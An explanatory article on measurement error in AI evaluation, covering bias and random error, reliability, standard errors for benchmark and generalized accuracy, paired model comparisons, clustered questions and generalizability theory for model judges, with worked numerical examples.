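# Measurement Error and Reliability in AI Evaluation Scores and Human Feedback

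## The parts of a measured score

Measurement error is the difference between a measured value and the quantity somebody wanted to know. Psychologists and pollsters have studied it for more than a century, and it affects tests of AI systems in the same way. An AI evaluation gives a system a set of inputs, applies a grading rule to the outputs and reports a number, often the percentage of tasks the system got right. Companies use these numbers to choose between systems, and governments use them to judge risks. The number depends only partly on the system's ability. It also depends on the choice of questions, the wording of the instructions, chance variation in the system's answers and the habits of whoever grades them. The same is true of human feedback, which consists of people's ratings of AI outputs and choices between them. Developers use this feedback to test and train models.

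### How evaluators score AI systems

The simplest way to grade a model's answers is with an answer key. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator stores the right option for each question, and a program compares the model's choice with it. For computer code, the key can be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its behaviour. A fixed collection of questions with a grading rule is called a benchmark. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this kind of grading as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the expected pattern. The guide gives an example from Anthropic's own testing, in which its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the key allowed for.

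Essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, so people grade them. A human rater may score a response against a rubric, which sets out what a response must contain to earn each mark. In a pairwise comparison, the rater instead sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such choices can be combined to rank a set of models. Human grading is slow and expensive, and RAND, an American research organisation, says that this expense and the crudeness of automatic metrics hold back the evaluation of open-ended tasks.

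Language models have therefore taken over much of the grading. A model judge receives the question, the response and usually a rubric, and returns a score or a preference. Developers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". A judge can give the same response different marks at different times, and it may favour responses that the people it replaces would not. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample. One evaluation may combine several methods, such as unit tests to check whether a program works and a judge to assess whether its code is readable.

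### True score and random error

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare a benchmark to a psychological test, with the models as test takers and the questions as test items. The comparison is useful because psychologists have a standard model for test scores. It splits an observed score $X$ into two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$T$ is the true score, the average we would get across all the conditions we regard as equally acceptable. $E$ is random error, which varies between measurements. The model assumes that $E$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with $T$, so on average the error favors neither strong nor weak test takers.

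*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey respondent who watched three hours of television a day last week. Asked twice, the person says two hours one time and four the other. The answers differ because of memory and rounding, even though the viewing they describe is the same.

The true score describes the respondent in a survey, the AI model in a benchmark, and the output being rated when people rate outputs. For example, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, a 2026 paper on machine marking, treats an essay's true score as the average mark it would receive from a whole population of raters. Disagreement between two raters is then error in measuring the essay, although it may also reveal a lot about the raters.

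Most evaluators use this model without writing it down. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that reporting the average of a model's answers treats each answer as an unbiased but noisy reading of ability. They doubt that this assumption holds for AI. A language model's results shift with the phrasing of a question, the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, and any instructions that precede the question. These shifts are systematic, so an error term that averages to zero cannot represent them.

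### Bias

The remedy is a third term. Let $C$ be the correct value, the quantity the evaluator wants to know, and let $B$ be the bias, a deviation in a constant direction:

$$X = C + B + E$$

Repeated measurements now settle on $C + B$, which takes the place of $T$. The true score, in other words, can be wrong.

Suppose careful experts have marked every answer in a writing test and established that a model's correct score is 73 out of 100. An automated judge then scores the model four times and returns 74, 78, 75 and 77. The mean is 76, so the estimated bias is 76 − 73 = +3. The four scores differ from their mean by −2, +2, −1 and +1. The squares of these deviations add up to 10, and dividing by three (one less than the number of scores) gives a variance of about 3.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.8. The judge's scores are therefore about three points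 too high on average, and they typically vary around that average by a point or two at random.

An evaluator could not detect the three points of bias from the four readings without the experts' 73. An evaluator can see random error by measuring again, but estimating bias takes a better measurement from another source, and an evaluator who had one for every item would not need the judge. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same point about human labels.

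Whether an effect counts as bias or random error depends on what changes between repetitions. If a prompt's wording lowers a model's score by two points and every run uses that wording, the two points are a bias, and more runs will not remove them. If the evaluator instead draws a new wording for each run from a wide pool, the effects of wording average out, at least around the typical wording in the pool. Jo and Wilson's proposal relies on this kind of averaging, but they note that benchmarks usually contain a single hand-written phrasing of each question, so it does not happen in ordinary practice. Other biases remain however much the evaluator varies the conditions. For example, if every available judge favours long answers, a panel of judges will favour them too.

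### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation of 1.8 describes single runs of the judge. A report would normally give the mean of the four, which is steadier, because high and low readings partly cancel. The standard error is the standard deviation that a reported figure would show if one repeated the whole measurement many times. For the mean of $n$ independent readings with standard deviation $s$ it is

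$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or here 1.8/√4, about 0.9.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, usually the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the long-run average of the measurements. The 1.96 assumes a fairly large sample. With only four readings, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier should be about 3.2, which gives an interval from 73.1 to 78.9. That range only just excludes 73, so four runs are rather weak evidence that the judge is biased. If the evaluator ran the judge 400 times and the mean stayed at 76, the interval would shrink to between 75.8 and 76.2. The result would be very precise but still three points too high, and the interval would not show this because it covers only random error.

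For questions marked right or wrong there is a shortcut. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion $p$ correct on $n$ independent questions as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 questions. If a model solves 80% of them, its score has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. The same score on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, has an interval from about 79% to 81%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

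The interval around a score also depends on whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the interval is larger for the wider population because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score.

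### Reliability

An error of two points matters little if models differ by thirty, and a great deal if they differ by one. Reliability expresses this as a ratio. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things measured:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The second form follows because random error is uncorrelated with the true score, so their variances add. If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of four points) and the error variance is 4 (two points), reliability is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. Reliability depends on the group as well as the test. Among closely matched models whose true scores had a variance of only 4, the same test would have a reliability of 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper, shows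 that a coefficient reported for a judge can therefore mostly reflect the set of responses it scored.

If the judge adds three points to every model's score, the differences between scores stay the same, and so does every variance in the formula. Reliability is still 0.8, although each score is wrong by three points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate.

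A constant bias does not change the ranking of the models. A bias that favours some models over others is more harmful because it can change the ranking, and it can also raise reliability. Suppose the judge favours the style of certain models, and the resulting bonuses and penalties have a variance of 4 across the group and are unrelated to the models' correct scores. These bonuses and penalties recur whenever the judge scores the same models, so they enter the formula as if they were real differences.

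| Bias in the scores | Stable variance | Error variance | Reliability | Share due to correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +3 for every model | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Differs between models | 16 + 4 = 20 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the judge looks slightly more reliable than before, but a smaller share of its score reflects the quality of the work.

Reliability also yields the standard error of measurement, $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which gives an error margin for a single model's score. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a benchmark whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. Its standard error of measurement is about 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about 3.2 points either way. The margin for a difference between two models is wider, about 4.4 points, because it includes the errors of both scores.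 Many neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard differ by less than that, so even a reliability of 0.90 may not be enough to separate them.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on model judges, connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. This pairing works well as a first approximation, and it explains why agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Harvey and colleagues observe that annotators who misread an instruction in the same way will agree and all be wrong.

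Validity requires more than the absence of bias, because the same score can support one conclusion but not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's score on ImageNet is good evidence of how it would do on further pictures from the same source, provided that the developers did not train it on the test pictures and that there are enough test pictures, drawn independently from that source. To conclude that the field has made progress on recognising images in general, one must also assume that ImageNet represents the general task, and a larger test set does not support that assumption.

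Evaluators need evidence of several kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test captures the concept it is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. External validity is whether test results carry over to real conditions. *Measurement Without Validity*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, adds content validity (whether the test covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure) and predictive validity (how well the score forecasts a separately measured outcome, such as performance after deployment).

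The Stanford chapter treats reliability as a precondition of validity, on the grounds that a procedure that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. This is right for a single reading that is nearly all noise, but too strict for the procedure as a whole, because the average of many noisy but unbiased readings can still be trustworthy. If the readings are biased, averaging them does not remove the bias.

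### Where the ideas came from

The model of true score and error comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for errors in the underlying measurements, and in 1968 Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the full theory in a textbook. Lee Cronbach and colleagues followed with another version in 1972. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that this version replaces the single error term with several, one for each source of variation, such as the question or the rater. Survey researchers built on the same model to study mistaken answers, and epidemiologists and econometricians used it to study misclassified cases and how noisy data make real relationships look weaker than they are.

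Machine learning adopted these ideas piecemeal. Chew and colleagues trace one line of work to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a method for estimating the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. Benchmarks have a separate origin in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted shared tasks with public training data and scores on data that developers had not seen. Public leaderboards grew out of that practice. Psychometricians had been checking predictions on fresh data since early in the twentieth century, according to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), but psychometrics and machine learning developed largely apart. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied reliability and validity to questions of fairness in computer systems, and in 2025 Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative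 AI is a social-science measurement problem.

Everyday practice changed more slowly. In November 2024, Miller of Anthropic found error bars "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer evaluations, though the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models was a recent exception. A year later, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) described psychometric methods for checking test questions as still rarely applied to AI benchmarks. By July 2026, the International Network was advising evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results.

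## Error from the choice of questions and from repeated runs

An evaluator who follows that advice has to decide which standard error to report, because a score can vary for more than one reason. On a test with an answer key and a single prompt, the benchmark could have included different questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. In other setups, prompts and judges also add variance. Miller used the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, to separate the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance in the model's answers to them.

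### Splitting the variance

Write the model's score on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that question over an unlimited number of runs, and $\epsilon_i$ is the chance deviation on one run. The deviation averages to zero on every question, easy or hard, so it is uncorrelated with $x_i$ and the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\sigma_Q^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_i)]}_{\sigma_R^2}$$

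The question-sampling variance, $\sigma_Q^2$, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The run-to-run variance, $\sigma_R^2$, measures how much the model's answers to the same question differ, averaged over the questions.

When answers are simply right or wrong, $x_i$ is the probability $p_i$ that the model gets question $i$ right, and the variance of a single answer is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the average of the $p_i$ is $\mu$, then

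$$\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_R^2 = (\mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mu^2) + (\mu - \mathbb{E}[p^2]) = \mu(1-\mu)$$

Accuracy therefore determines the total variance but not how it splits between question sampling and repeated runs. At 60% accuracy, the total is 0.24. All of this is question-sampling variance if the model always solves the same 60% of the questions, and run-to-run variance if it has a 60% chance of solving each question.

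With $n$ independent questions and $K$ runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}\right)$$

More questions shrink both parts. More runs shrink only the second.

Estimating the two parts requires at least two runs per question. The evaluator computes the variance of the answers to each question, dividing by $K-1$, and averages over questions to get $\sigma_R^2$. Subtracting $\sigma_R^2/K$ from the variance of the question averages then gives $\sigma_Q^2$. The subtraction is necessary because an average of a few runs still varies by chance, and this variation would otherwise be counted as a difference in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the estimate without the subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With five runs per question, the estimated question-sampling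 variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

A common shortcut is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the variance of the overall scores. This measures only run-to-run error, and does so imprecisely. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate.

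### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether question-sampling variance belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, formally define the two kinds of accuracy described earlier: benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences in their difficulty cause no error. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions matters too:

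$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nK}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_R^2/K}{n}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions, with a question-sampling variance of 0.15 and a run-to-run variance of 0.09. With one run, the standard error of generalized accuracy is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. With ten runs, it falls to √(0.159/200), or 2.8 points. The standard error of benchmark accuracy with ten runs is √(0.009/200), or 0.7 points.

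| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 points |

The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives 3.5 points. This is correct for generalized accuracy after one run but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST shows the same pattern in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

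A worse mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 independent answers. The formula then gives 1.1 points, which is not the standard error of either quantity. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For GPT-4.1, which solved about 60% of them, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for these 99. Across models, the pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

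*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the fixed target when describing performance on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed bank of questions or comparing two models on the same problems. The wider target is appropriate when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. Wang thinks the fixed target is rarely what people want, except in cases such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. These two views conflict on model comparisons, where the choice of target should depend on the conclusion being drawn. An evaluator who concludes that model A does better on these 200 questions has to account only for run-to-run error. Concluding that model A is better at mathematics also requires accounting for error from the choice of questions, and it assumes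 that the 200 questions resemble the rest of mathematics, which no standard error can establish.

### How much repetition helps

In the worked example, going from one run to ten cuts the standard error for generalized accuracy by about a fifth, and further runs barely reduce it. More runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1 + \sigma_R^2/\sigma_Q^2$, here 1.6. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34 on their programming problems, so even unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%. Their repeated runs varied little, because on about 80% of the problems a model got the same result all five times. Repeated runs would help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

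Even so, several runs can be worth paying for if new questions are expensive. Let $c_q$ be the cost of writing and checking a question and $c_r$ the cost of one answer. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_Q^2}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

If a question costs 100 times as much as an answer, the variances in the worked example call for about eight runs per question.

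Some multiple-choice tests don't need repeated runs. If the model gives its answer in the first word it produces, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. Miller notes that this eliminates run-to-run variance. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Miller advises against trying to get steadier scores by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the question-sampling variance is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the question-sampling variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged,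 and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs. If the chances instead run evenly from 1/3 to 1, temperature zero also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, and that score may describe a model that nobody uses. Wang's data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Most of the error came from question sampling at a temperature of 0.2 and from run-to-run variation at 0.8, and the totals were similar.

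### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluations exist to compare models. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of their variances. Usually they answer the same set, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) likens this to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. A hard set of questions pulls down both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The evaluator can take advantage of this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, then computing the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. Its variance is

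$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

The covariance involves only $x_A$ and $x_B$ because the models' chance deviations are unrelated. Pairing therefore reduces question-sampling variance but not run-to-run variance.

Suppose a second model has the same variances as the one in the worked example, and the two models' chances of success correlate at 0.8 across questions. The question-sampling variance of the difference is 0.15 + 0.15 − 2(0.8)(0.15) = 0.06, and the run-to-run variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. On 200 questions with one run each, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.9 points to 3.5. With ten runs each, it falls to 2.0. Repeated runs hardly reduced the error in a single model's score, but they help much more here because pairing has already removed most of the variance that they can't reduce.

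Wang examined how often real models behave like this, using millions of stored answers to individual questions. The study computed the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark, over 100,000 pairs in all. Where models had answered each question more than once, it also separated the two kinds of variance. MATH500 had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had only one, from a public leaderboard, so the study could compute only the total variance for that benchmark.

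On most benchmarks the total followed a simple rule of thumb:

$$SE(A - B) \approx SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With pairing, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large. Wang explains this rule with a model in which both systems have the same chance of success on any given question. These chances follow a U-shaped distribution (a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$), so most questions are either easy or hard, and the paired variance is exactly $p(1-p)$. Readers can apply the rule to other people's results if they know the accuracy and the number of questions.

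Wang gives typical figures for two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. "Averaging" means using enough runs to remove most of the run-to-run error.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
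| Paired, averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave unpaired confidence intervals of about ±7 points on such tests. By that method, a difference between two models must be about 10 points to be statistically significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

In most paired comparisons, run-to-run variance exceeded question-sampling variance, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the question-sampling standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the choice of problems accounted for nearly all the error, mostly because that result concerned single scores rather than paired differences. Pairing cancels much of the question-sampling variance because models trained on similar data tend to get the same questions wrong. The study's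 low temperature of 0.3 also kept run-to-run variance down. Even with pairing, a small benchmark may not distinguish models with similar scores. In Zhou and colleagues' own paired analysis, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard remained statistically indistinguishable.

In an example from Wang, two versions of a coding model started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and then trained differently. In a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified with one answer per task, their scores differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging the answers over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging will make any consistent difference significant, however small, so the evaluator still has to judge whether it is big enough to matter. Averaging also removes variation from the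 score that users still experience, because they mostly ask once.

The study covers only tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and it doesn't account for groups of related questions. The rule of thumb also underestimates the error on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because their results there are closer to independent. A paired standard error applies only to one pair of models, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show which models really differ.

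The same variances determine how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, while keeping false alarms to 5%, Miller's formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{R,A}^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_{R,B}^2}{K_B}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ is the question-sampling variance of the difference. With the variances above, detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,100 questions with one run each, or about 680 with ten. Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of AI agents, has fewer than 100.

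### Modelling the questions

The methods so far rely on averages and make few assumptions about the data. Keller and colleagues compare them with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. The regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. Generalized accuracy is then the average of $p_{ij}$ over that whole distribution, including questions that the benchmark happens not to contain.

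Keller and colleagues tested the mixed model on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals were widest for simple averages of one run, narrower for averages over several runs, and narrowest for the mixed model.

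The narrower interval depends on extra assumptions, which in the simple version above are that a hard question is equally hard for every model on the log-odds scale and that question difficulties follow a bell curve. If the difficulties fall into two clumps, or if some questions suit some models better than others, the interval may be wrong. NIST says that the approach offers ways to check its assumptions, and that it performs well when the statistical model is "well specified". An evaluator who can't check the assumptions is safer with the wider interval.

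The regression can also help diagnose a benchmark. The 22 models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with arguments to judge as logically valid or invalid. On the table task, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their results varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore be a better use of the same money for the table task, and extra runs would be better for the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Either the models struggle with different things than people do, or the labels are poor.

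### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas above assume that questions are independent. Often they aren't. A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail most of them. Miller proposed clustered standard errors for such tests, a method from the social sciences. For each group $c$, the evaluator takes how far each question's score lies above or below the overall average and adds these deviations up to get $D_c$. Then

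$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If scores within a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations partly cancel in each $D_c$, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If a group's questions always succeed or fail together, the deviations do not cancel, and each group counts as one observation.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

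Survey statisticians have a shorter formula for planning. With $m$ questions per group, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by filling in templates with new names and numbers. The score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

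Clustered methods work poorly when there are few groups. Qiu resampled whole templates from the test, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, and the resulting intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with ten templates. For a set of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a single software project, the intervals never contained the correct score, because tasks from one project give no information about how projects differ. To correct this, Qiu estimated $\rho$ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. Results from ten earlier systems were enough for SWE-bench. The correction did not work well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

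### Small benchmarks

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. To test how many scores are enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known accuracies on tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals from smaller tests missed more often.

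The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

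With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20 and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. Both also work on large tests, so an evaluator doesn't need to decide when a test is large enough for the usual formula.

Small samples also make clustered and paired confidence intervals unreliable. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found only one method reliable at every sample size, a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. They also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster in simulations of tests with 15 to 100 questions. This method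 adds one imaginary question that only the first model gets right and one that only the second gets right, then applies the ordinary paired formula.

Both studies warn against the bootstrap, a popular technique that resamples the questions many times and records how much the score moves. It can't reveal kinds of question that are missing from a small sample. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

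## Error from prompts, judges and test software

The methods above hold the prompt, the judge and the test software fixed. Another evaluator might word the instructions differently, use another judge, or run an AI agent inside different software, and get a different score on the same questions. An interval that accounts only for variation across questions and runs leaves this error out, and a longer test does not reduce it. With generalizability theory, a version of test theory that Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, researchers can estimate how much error each source contributes and use those estimates to predict how precise other test designs would be.

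### Generalizability theory step by step

The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, such as the essays in a competition or the AI systems on a leaderboard. The evaluator then names the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different. The usual facets are items, prompt wordings, judges and repeated runs. An item is a question, or a question together with the response that a judge grades.

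For each facet, the evaluator also has to decide which alternatives would have been equally acceptable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on language models as raters, Kishore (2026) accepts a reworded instruction as another prompt if it keeps the same rubric and scale, but adding a criterion to the instruction creates a different test.

Then comes a small pilot with a crossed design, in which every judge grades every item under every prompt, preferably more than once. Crossing makes it possible to distinguish a judge that is strict about everything from one that dislikes particular responses. With only items and judges, the score that judge $j$ gives item $i$ is

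$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far item $i$ tends to score above or below it, and $b_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$. The last term is the interaction, the part of the score that the item and the judge's general leniency do not explain. If each judge grades each item once, the interaction also contains run-to-run variation.

The pilot gives an estimate of each variance component. For $n_I$ items and $n_J$ judges, the interaction variance $\hat\sigma_{IJ}^2$ is the sum of the squared leftovers divided by $(n_I-1)(n_J-1)$. The other two are

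$$\hat\sigma_J^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{judge averages}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_{IJ}^2}{n_I} \qquad \hat\sigma_I^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{item averages}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_{IJ}^2}{n_J}$$

As with repeated runs, the subtractions remove chance differences between the averages. With more facets, evaluators usually fit a mixed model, which gives the same estimates when the data are complete and also works when some grades are missing.

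The last step is a decision study, which projects the error of designs that nobody has run yet. Each component shrinks with the number of conditions that the new design averages over:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma_{IJ}^2}{n_I n_J}$$

Suppose judges mark one system's responses as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0), and about 90% pass. The pilot gives variances of 0.06 for items, 0.002 for judges and 0.03 for item by judge.

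| Items | Judges | Gradings | Standard error | Standard error without the judge term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |

Adding items does not reduce the judge variance. Although that variance looks tiny, its square root is about 4.5 points, so the standard error with a single judge cannot fall below that. Adding three judges reduces the standard error far more than adding 1,800 items, and it costs less.

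The last column is correct if the claim is only about these particular judges' verdicts on other items, which makes the judges a fixed facet. They are a random facet if the evaluator regards them as a sample of the judges that would have been acceptable. This choice resembles the one between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and it can change the result just as much.

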